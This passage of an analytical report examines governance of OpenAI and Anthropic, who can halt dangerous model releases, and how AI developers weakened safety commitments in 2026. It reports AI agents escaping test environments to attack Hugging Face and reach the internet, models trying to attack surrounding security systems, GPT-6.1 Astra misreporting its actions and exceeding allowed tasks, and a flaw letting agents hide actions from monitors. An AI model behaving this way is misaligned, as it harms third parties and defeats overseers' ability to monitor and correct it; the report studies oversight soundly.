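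OpenAI says that the overlap avoids fragmented governance, and this argument has some merit. A separate Foundation board that met four times a year would know less about the business, and in Aghion and Tirole's model, a formal right may be worth little to someone who lacks information. But directors get this information by taking part in the decisions they are supposed to check.

Two directors now sit on the OpenAI Foundation's board but not the company's. One is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The attorneys general required a second within a year, and the Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, who also joined the committee. Christiano led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human intentions until 2021 and later worked on testing advanced models for the US government. Both can attend the company's board meetings as non-voting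 observers. If nobody else has left, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards.

### Who could stop a dangerous release

Suppose OpenAI's testers find that a new model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, and managers want to release it in two weeks. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's main frontier safety framework, the internal Safety Advisory Group would first judge how dangerous the model is and whether its safeguards are good enough. Altman or someone he designates would then decide whether to release the model.

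If managers chose to go ahead, the company's board or the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee could overrule them. The committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release even when the model is within the framework's risk limits. The full Foundation board could replace the company's directors, and an attorney general could go to court.

| Who | What they can do | What they would need to know |
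|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Assess the danger and the safeguards | The test results and how reliable they are |
| Altman or his designate | Hold back the model | The group's findings, including any disagreement |
| The company's board | Overrule managers, considering only the mission | That managers plan to release the model despite a serious risk |
| Safety and Security Committee | Require safeguards or halt the release | The same, early enough to act |
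| The Foundation's board | Replace the company's directors | That those directors are neglecting the mission |
| Attorneys general | Go to court | Enough evidence to show a breach |

The groups lower in this table generally have more formal authority but less information. The testers know the most but can't block a release by themselves. The attorneys general can enforce OpenAI's promises, but the Foundation only has to notify them of certain structural changes, such as a sale of control or a new mission, 21 days in advance. The published terms don't require OpenAI to warn them about a dangerous release.

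Kolter is better informed than most outsiders would be. Delaware's terms entitle him to everything the company's directors regularly receive, plus any other safety information they get. But if managers kept a worrying test result from the directors, he would not receive it either. The committee could ask for more information, though it would need some reason to suspect the result existed.

The committee's power also depends on what counts as a safety decision. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval rights, so outsiders don't know how the contract defines "safety and security".

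A power to halt releases also does little to prevent a model from causing harm before its release. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later.

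The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops its models, so it could probably have demanded better safeguards for these tests. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes separate precautions for research, internal use and public release. A committee that waited for a release decision would see only the last stage.

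### Whether the committee has used its power

Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, argued that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Some evidence emerged in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, where Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said that the committee met no pushback.

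This is better evidence of a working guardian than any legal document, and it counts against the claim that the nonprofit's control is empty. But Kolter did not say publicly which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. A manager who already needs another week to finish a test has little reason to resist a delay. Agreeing to wait three months while a competitor takes the customers would be much stronger evidence. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has not yet asked for anything very expensive.

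The major pauses of 2026 don't settle the question. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the concerns to the company's researchers and does not mention the committee. The committee may have been involved privately, but the public evidence suggests that managers stopped the release themselves.

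The committee may also lack the staff to do more. Its members are part-time directors, and as of September, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization", even though the nonprofit's committee can overrule the company on safety.

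OpenAI has since given some outsiders the kind of access the committee needs. In November its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can use source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers responsible. If the committee could direct a team with this access, it would depend much less on what managers chose to tell it.

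### Enforcement in court

As one of OpenAI's early donors, Musk sued to enforce its original purpose. He claimed that Altman had in effect stolen a charity, and asked the court to dismantle the for-profit business and remove Altman. Altman answered that Musk was a co-founder who could not accept losing control.

On 18 May 2026 a federal jury in Oakland found that Musk had waited too long to sue. The judge said she would have dismissed the case herself, as Gadinis recounts in Fortune. The verdict therefore didn't establish whether OpenAI had broken its promises. A successful appeal on the time limit would only reopen that question.

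Time limits on lawsuits are especially a problem when a mission erodes gradually. OpenAI took investors' money in 2019, expanded its partnership with Microsoft over several years, and removed the profit cap in 2025. A donor who sues after the first step may be unable to show harm, but may miss the deadline by waiting until the harm is obvious. Most members of the public could not have sued because they had not donated to OpenAI.

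The attorneys general are in a better position, and in this case Tallarita's doubt that they would find the time looks too pessimistic. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

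According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations. Bonta brought the case under California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which also apply to companies without a nonprofit parent. He sued four months after the attack, so even if he wins, the case would show only that the state can punish a failure of oversight, not that it can prevent one.

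### What a stock market listing could change

OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for a public share offering (Wehner, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, 2026). Altman has since ruled out a listing this year, calling it "ill-advised" while concerns about AI safety continue (NPR, *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records*, 2026).

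If OpenAI went public under the present terms, investors could buy shares but not choose the directors. OpenAI would need the Foundation's written approval to create a new class of stock that carries the right to vote for directors, or to weaken the Foundation's stock. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that these rights, and the committee's contractual powers, would survive a listing.

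If OpenAI's bankers argued that investors would pay more for shares with a say over the board, the Foundation could refuse. Its directors would have to weigh control of the board against a higher price for the Foundation's own 26 per cent stake, and most of them would also have considered the proposal as directors of the company. The attorneys general would get 21 days' notice before the Foundation agreed to reduce its rights, but that is enough time to object only if they can quickly work out how the change would affect the Foundation's control.

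## Anthropic: a trust, its founders and the stock market

Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee. Anthropic's seven co-founders, who had all worked at OpenAI, set up a separate oversight body in 2023, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Its trustees elect some of Anthropic's directors but have no financial stake in the company. None of the current trustees is a director.

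The founders wanted to commit Anthropic to safety while letting investors earn a profit, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Becoming a public benefit corporation allowed the directors to weigh the public's interests against the investors'. The trust's special stock was meant to give it influence over the choice of those directors.

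A few months later, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the trust "could not remove the CEO or President", even after it gained its full share of the board. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought a repeat was possible. She was probably right, because a majority of directors can normally dismiss a chief executive, regardless of who elected those directors.

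### The trustees and their appointments

The trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so neither investors nor the public choose them. Paul Christiano, an early trustee, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee.

The four trustees in October 2026 came from fields other than AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees with this experience may be good at questioning managers, but they would need expert help to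 judge whether a model had been adequately tested for biological-weapons risks.

The trustees have been slow to build a majority on the board. In late 2023 they elected one of five directors, and Anthropic expected that to rise to three. They appointed Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in May 2025 (Advanced Television, *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board*, 2025). By 2026 the trust had the right to fill four of the board's seven seats. But Jay Kreps, one of the directors it had elected, resigned in May, and the trustees had not replaced him by 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops. They had elected only three of the six serving directors as the listing approached.

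Stockholders could also take away the trust's powers through its kill switch. Before the listing, outsiders knew that this required a large majority of stockholders, but not the details. loops found nothing in the company's September 2026 charter that let stockholders overrule the trust, and concluded that the kill switch must be in the trust's agreement, which was not public. The title *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) expresses the obvious worry about such a provision.

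### Five classes of stock

Anthropic divided its stock into five classes for the November 2026 offering. Public investors could buy only Class A.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |
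| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| F | The founders' company, Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of directors outside the trust's seats | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors; generally no other votes | None |

Each co-founder who remains in Founder LLC has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Any four of the seven can therefore decide how to vote the share, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If they can't reach a majority, the share follows the split among the public's Class A votes, which gives public shareholders real influence. For example, if Class A holders vote 70 to 30 for a proposal, it passes.

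The founders also own Class A stock. The holdings Financial Express lists add up to about 1.7 billion shares, roughly an eighth of the total after the offering. Their control doesn't depend on keeping those shares, and new stock can't dilute their 50.1 per cent of the vote. Anthropic described the arrangement in its prospectus as having no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

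### Two disputed powers

Reports differ on how freely the trustees can choose a majority of the board. The Tech Portal reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors. A wire story carried by La Nación, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reports that the trust elects only three directly and shareholders elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that director, and the founders are expected to control the committee.

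The opening pages of the prospectus leave open whether the trust freely chooses all four Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board. Anthropic wrote there that the trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove them. This could still be true if the seventh director belongs to Class T but needs the committee's approval, because "generally" could allow for that exception.

Nasdaq usually requires a listed company to have an independent nominating committee. Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company". According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, it has used the exemption to give a committee seat to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is also a co-founder and the chief executive's sister. If the La Nación account is right, the trust's power over the board allowed a founder to join the committee that can limit that power.

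The other dispute is about who can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees to do so together. Anthropic's description of Class E, the employees' stock, is consistent with this reading, since that class votes on "certain limited matters", but Anthropic doesn't specify those matters there. The charter that loops examined predates the changes Anthropic made for the listing, so it can't rule out Mowshowitz's account.

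If Mowshowitz is right, the worry that outside investors could overrule the trust is largely out of date. They would need the founders' support to do so, while the founders would need only the employees' support, so the people the trust is supposed to check would have the power to remove it.

### If the trustees want to hold back a model

Suppose Anthropic has a model that would bring in $15 billion a year, but tests suggest it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The founders think the safeguards are good enough and plan to release it in two weeks, but the trustees want to wait.

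The trustees first have to find out about the danger. According to loops, Anthropic must notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Loops does not mention ordinary releases to customers, so the trustees might have to rely on warnings from managers or from the board's safety and risk committee. In October, the committee's members were Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. The trust had elected both, so it had at least chosen the directors most likely to see a warning.

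The trustees can't order a pause themselves. They can ask the directors to vote for one, but those directors have their own duty to balance profit against the public's interests and may disagree with the people who elected them. Suppose the trust's other three directors favour a pause and the three shareholder-elected directors favour release. The seventh seat then decides the result:

| The seventh seat | First vote | What the trustees can do next |
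|---|---|---|
| Director favours a pause | 4–3 for a pause | They have what they want |
| Director favours release, and the trustees can replace them freely | 4–3 for release | Replace the director and seek another vote |
| Director favours release, and the committee must approve a replacement | 4–3 for release | Persuade the committee or another director |
| Empty | 3–3, and the chief executive breaks the tie | Fill the seat, with the committee's consent if needed |

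The last row relies on a rule in the September charter that lets the chief executive break ties if he is a director and has no conflict of interest. If Anthropic kept that rule after the listing, leaving one of the trust's seats empty lets the founders win a vote they might otherwise lose.

Delay also favors the founders, who can release the model on schedule unless somebody stops them. The trustees may have to find a new director, who would then need to understand the test results before voting. The trustees had already left Kreps's seat empty for more than four months. A late decision could still help, because Anthropic can cut off access to a model that runs on its own computers, but by then somebody may have used it to plan an attack.

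Even a 4–3 vote for a pause might not end the dispute. On Mowshowitz's account, the founders could threaten to leave or ask employees to help them overrule the trust. If the directors dismissed Dario Amodei to enforce the pause, employees might follow him, the same danger OpenAI's board faced in 2023.

Gadinis concludes that the trust can hold Anthropic accountable only up to a point. He says the trustees can't control everyday decisions and, if they disagree with the directors, "may not be able to remove a majority" of them.

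### If the founders want the pause

Now suppose the founders want to hold back the same model and the trustees want to release it. The trustees have no financial reason to hurry, but they might believe that releasing it would speed up medical research, or that a less careful competitor will soon release something similar.

As long as the founders run the company, they can pause a release on their own much more easily than the trustees can. Dario Amodei can tell his staff not to release the model. To overrule him, the trustees would need four directors willing to order the release or replace him, and engineers willing to carry out the order.

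If the founders and trustees agree on a pause, public shareholders can't outvote them. Their Class A shares, together with those the founders own, carry at most 49.9 per cent of the general vote and no vote on the trust's directors. Anthropic's structure also blocks the kind of takeover Hart and Zingales describe, in which small shareholders sell to a bidder who abandons the company's principles, because a bidder could buy every Class A share and still not control the board.

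Shareholders could sue, but directors who had weighed the danger against the lost profit would have a strong defence. The prospectus would also weaken any investor's claim to have been surprised. In it, Anthropic warned that its decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests" and could lower the value of Class A stock, according to The Straits Times. It also warned that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders.

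Shareholders' best remaining option is to sell. Suppose enough of them sell that the share price falls from $83 to $60, and Anthropic then needs to raise $50 billion. It would have to issue about 830 million new shares, rather than about 600 million at the old price. The founders would keep 50.1 per cent of the vote either way, but everyone who already had an economic stake, including employees, would be left with a smaller part of the company than if the price had held. This gives shareholders some influence over a long pause, though they can't decide when it ends.

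### The bills to pay

Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases by the time it listed, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal. Of this, $69.8 billion was due within a year. Anthropic had almost twice that amount, $131.8 billion, in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the offering. A pause of a few months would be expensive but would not bankrupt it.

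The other $825.6 billion is a bigger problem. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year. At that rate, paying this amount would take all of the company's revenue for roughly twelve years, so it needs to grow very quickly. Several of the deals cannot be cancelled, and some last ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). If a safety policy slowed its growth for several years, Anthropic would still have to pay for computers it had ordered in expectation of more customers.

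If a competitor offers a better model during a pause, customers can leave much faster than Anthropic can cut these costs. Many have no long-term contract and can switch immediately. The five largest customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

The strategic investors have less formal power than their size suggests, because Amazon and Google hold mainly non-voting stock. But both are also suppliers, and Anthropic owes them $110 billion and $114.5 billion respectively. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, which all sell computing power or chips, bought $26 billion of stock alongside the offering. A short pause might not hurt the suppliers much, because Anthropic would still have to pay for what it had ordered. They would have more reason to object to a lasting slowdown, which would reduce future orders.

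Employees' incentives have also changed. Most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell all their shares, but employees who aren't founders could sell up to 10 per cent of theirs from the first day. An employee who has already sold enough stock to buy a house may find it easier to support an expensive delay, or to resign in protest. One who still has most of her savings in the company can see from the share price how much each delay costs her.

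The founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Dario Amodei's shares were worth about $20 billion at the offering price. If he keeps a fifth, a pause that cuts the share price by 10 per cent would cost him about $400 million and leave about $1.6 billion less for charity. He would still have billions of dollars, so the personal loss might not influence him much. The loss to charity could matter more if he cares about the causes he plans to support. As with the OpenAI Foundation, the intention to spend money on good causes can become a reason to keep making it.

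The pledge also doesn't remove founders' other possible reasons to release a model, such as beating a rival, keeping talented staff, or proving that a careful company can lead the industry. Mowshowitz says Anthropic's core business plan in the prospectus is to use AI to improve its own AI, and that the company claims it will lose to competitors if it fails to do so. He also interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't unilaterally slow development. A founder who shared these views could give up all their stock and still oppose a long pause.

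Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, thinks the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly, according to La Nación. She doubts that people in Silicon Valley's "echo chambers" would ask the right questions about what benefits the public. She also wonders whether competition from less restricted Chinese models could lead American developers to loosen their safeguards. A voting structure that protects the founders from shareholders doesn't address either problem.

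### Founder control with a mission

In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) discusses with Tallarita what would make a safety commitment last when it seriously conflicts with profit. Tallarita's earlier question about who has the reasons, incentives and power to enforce such a commitment is a good way to judge Anthropic's structure. The trustees have a mission and some power, but no reward for using that power well. The founders have much more power and may care just as much about the mission, but they can't independently check themselves.

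None of the five classes gives a vote to people outside the company whom a dangerous model might harm, and those people don't choose the trustees either. They depend on two groups of insiders and appointees to consider their interests. The structure is often described as a way to serve everyone the company affects, but for now it is closer to founder control with a mission than to stakeholder governance. The trust makes Anthropic different from SpaceX, where Musk can elect the board himself, but how different depends heavily on whether the trustees can freely fill their fourth seat.

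The strongest argument for this arrangement is that somebody has to be able to refuse money. The seven founders, who left OpenAI together and pledged most of their wealth to charity, may be more willing to do so than pension fund managers, and may understand the models better than any outside trustee. They can also respond to a danger within hours and ignore the stock market. But if they misjudge the danger, or come to value winning more than safety, public shareholders can't replace them and the trustees may not be able to either.

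Gadinis thinks public disclosure could be as powerful as the formal structure, because investors will ask more questions and the company will want their trust. Disclosure could help the trustees by giving them more information to compare with what managers told them. But investors mostly ask about risks to their investment, and Anthropic can answer many safety questions without revealing the test results the trustees would need.

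### After the founders

The balance of power will change when most founders have left. According to Lichtenberg, the Class F share disappears after Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The Los Angeles Times instead reports that the share lasts about three years after fewer than three founders remain with the company. In both accounts, the trust's share has no expiry date.

Public shareholders will then have more say over the directors the trust doesn't elect. But KSL reports that the board will split into three groups with three-year terms, so if those directors' terms ended in different years, a hostile investor couldn't replace them all at once. The trust will still elect a majority of the board, so Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic once enough founders leave.

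That would make the trust much stronger when its members may never have worked with the people who wrote its mission. They would still choose their own successors, and would no longer face founders with half the votes. The danger would then be closer to the one Fried and Reiter saw at Ben & Jerry's, that guardians might misuse a power that is hard to take back. Whether anyone could still use the kill switch would depend on whose votes it requires once the Class F share is gone.

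## What happened when AI developers' commitments became costly

Between 2023 and 2026, several AI developers reached the point where keeping a safety commitment meant giving up money, time or scarce computing power. How they responded is better evidence of whether such commitments are enforced than their charters and voting rights, which determine only who could enforce them.

### Promises missed and rewritten

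In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new research team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, for use over the next four years. The team was to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than humans. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that share, and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

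If OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold in four years, the promised 20 per cent of its 2023 total would be only 2 per cent of the later total. But chips were scarce, and any chip the team used couldn't train or run a product. OpenAI hadn't promised a share for each year, so it could have claimed until 2027 that the computing power was still coming. The nonprofit controlled the company throughout, but there is no public evidence that either the board that dismissed Sam Altman or the one that replaced it made managers hand over the chips.

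Google could have kept one of its promises with much less effort. In 2023 it promised the White House that it would report on significant new models when it released them. In March 2025 it released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google treated the release as an experiment that didn't yet need a card, and published a short one about three weeks later. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its word, though they could only embarrass the company, not make it publish anything.

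Google also dropped a promise not to build AI for weapons. Employees had won this promise in 2018, when thousands of them protested against Google's work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Keeping it meant giving up military contracts. When Google removed it in February 2025, two senior executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI development amid global competition. Managers could withdraw the promise without asking employees or shareholders.

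OpenAI changed one of its commitments before having to act on it. In April 2025 it revised its Preparedness Framework so that it could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It said that it would first confirm that the danger had changed, that it would announce any adjustment publicly, and that the adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI decides for itself whether a case meets these conditions.

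Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause AI development when it released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as writing that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation. Semafor reported that, under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

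In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee defended the change in a personal capacity. The employee argued that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. But the employee admitted that outsiders could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast". In the comments, one reader quoted an earlier description of such commitments, in which a developer would delay a model "if needed" until its safeguards were ready. The reader thought it would be odd to read into this an unstated exception for cases where rivals carried on.

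Under earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic's board approved changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees therefore probably had a chance to object, but consultation did not give them a veto.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, grades developers twice a year, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own as their models approached dangerous thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI have unusual corporate structures, while Google DeepMind and Meta belong to ordinary listed companies, so the form of control made no visible difference to the promise that could cost a developer the most.

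### The argument from competition

The developers' main reason for weakening these promises is that pausing alone may not make anyone safer. According to GovAI, Anthropic argues that catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do. If the most careful developer stops, less careful ones may catch up and build the same dangerous technology.

This argument can be right, but it depends on two things a developer has to estimate. Suppose Anthropic believes that the chance of a disaster is 2 per cent if it keeps going, 1 per cent if it pauses and keeps its lead, and 3 per cent if it pauses and a careless rival overtakes it. If p is the probability that the rival overtakes it, the risk from pausing is:

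1% + p × 2%

A pause is therefore safer as long as p is below one half. Now suppose the rival is almost as careful as Anthropic, and the risk under its lead would be only 2.2 per cent. The risk from pausing becomes 1% + p × 1.2%, and a pause is safer unless the rival has more than an 83 per cent chance of overtaking. So the case against pausing is much stronger for a developer that believes its rivals are careless.

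Most people who run an AI developer probably think it is more careful than its competitors. They can all use that belief to justify continuing, and if they all do, nobody pauses. A promise with an exception for rivals is also harder for outsiders to enforce, because they would need to know how capable the rivals' unreleased models are and how well the rivals protect them.

A developer can apparently lose ground within months if its models fall behind in quality. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, which was slow for Anthropic. He thinks its models had fallen behind in practical quality while GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new model, impressed customers. But Anthropic's revenue still grew, and OpenAI did well in the same quarter even though it had paused some of its training for two weeks. This suggests that a developer can survive a short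 pause, though the same might not be true of a six-month pause.

Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all endorsed the option of slowing down together. According to the Future of Life Institute, their proposals would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that others could verify. None of the three companies offered to go first, and their proposals didn't specify what would trigger or end a pause, or who would judge. If the argument from competition is correct, asking for a joint pause is sensible, but a developer also gives up nothing by asking for one that may never happen.

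### What developers gave up in 2026

Developers accepted some real costs in 2026. A decision made before anything goes wrong is better evidence that a safety commitment works than one made after an incident, when the company must also worry about customers, lawsuits and regulators.

| Decision | What prompted it | Before or after a breach | Length or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos from the public, April | The model's skill at hacking | Before any known breach | Public release of a successor with more safeguards in June |
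| OpenAI pauses training of models meant for release | Hugging Face attack | After | Two weeks |
| OpenAI slows Astra, 7 August | Signs that Astra might reach the highest danger level | Before any by Astra, but after Hugging Face | Release began on 3 September |
| OpenAI holds back its largest planned training run | Both of OpenAI's concerns above | After | Restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic pauses outside tests and risky training environments | Break-ins by its models | After | Several weeks, longer for some |
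| Meta delays a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Before, by Meta's account | A later launch |
| OpenAI stops training its most capable models, 20 September | An agent reached the internet | After | 11 days |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | Before | No October launch |

Anthropic's decision not to release its Mythos model to the public is one of the better examples of caution before harm. The Future of Life Institute reports that the model found thousands of unknown security flaws, including some in almost every major operating system and browser, and that a run could cost less than $50. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* reports that, around the time of the decision, Anthropic moved many employees, including about 150 product engineers, to security, reliability and privacy. If each engineer cost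 $1 million a year, the total would be $150 million, about 0.2 per cent of Anthropic's later annual revenue rate of $68 billion. The products they would otherwise have built may have been worth much more.

Anthropic also gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its models, because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. No accident prompted the company to keep this costly promise. But when an interviewer later asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he didn't know how the military had used the system. He maintained that the use didn't cross Anthropic's red lines, because a human had made the final decision. A developer that refuses a contract on principle can still be unable to check how an existing customer uses its models.

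OpenAI's treatment of Astra is the closest example of a safety framework working as written. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model at the "Critical" level needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models over such a risk. It also reported that OpenAI had voluntarily told the White House about the delay.

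OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and announced that the safeguards were now good enough for release. OpenAI had judged both the danger and the safeguards itself. Its evidence included a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did.

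But the UK's AI Security Institute found that, in a simulation, Astra was more likely than the older model to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The two tests measured different behaviour, so both results could be correct. A company that wants to release a model can more easily judge its safeguards adequate if it also chooses which test matters.

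OpenAI was also rewriting the framework while applying it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company said it was making the changes now that models were approaching the framework's thresholds. The new rules could be stricter, and OpenAI had already added safeguards that the old ones didn't require. But outsiders will struggle to hold a developer to a threshold that it can revise as soon as a model reaches it.

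OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before releasing it, though safety may not have been the only reason. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in some tests the model didn't accurately disclose what it had done and went beyond the tasks it was allowed to perform. Paying customers dislike both behaviors, so a company that cared only about profit might also have held the model back. OpenAI also had other products to sell in the meantime, having added two models to its GPT-6 range the week before and planned to release more soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

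In September 2026, ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg had cited Meta's delay of its Muse model while implying that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. Because Zuckerberg controlled Meta's votes, other shareholders could not have prevented the delay or forced him to make it.

### After the break-ins

OpenAI's longest list of concessions followed the Hugging Face attack in July. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the company's latest models meant for release. Smaller training runs continued. OpenAI said its new security rules had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure.

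OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used by the activity being monitored. Its 2023 promise was for 20 per cent of all the computing power it then had, and was meant for research. Still, after an attack on another company, OpenAI found computing power for safety on a scale that its own researchers had struggled to get.

The new system had its first public test within weeks. On 20 September a model in training that was supposed to work offline used a flaw in OpenAI's network to reach a public chatbot. The monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI didn't stop the run until about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. In August OpenAI had said that for the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Because the rule set a specific time limit, outsiders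 could see that OpenAI missed it by about two hours, if this was such an alert.

OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped their test environments and reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. The pause therefore improved safety and showed that the earlier fixes had not been enough.

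Later that month, two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

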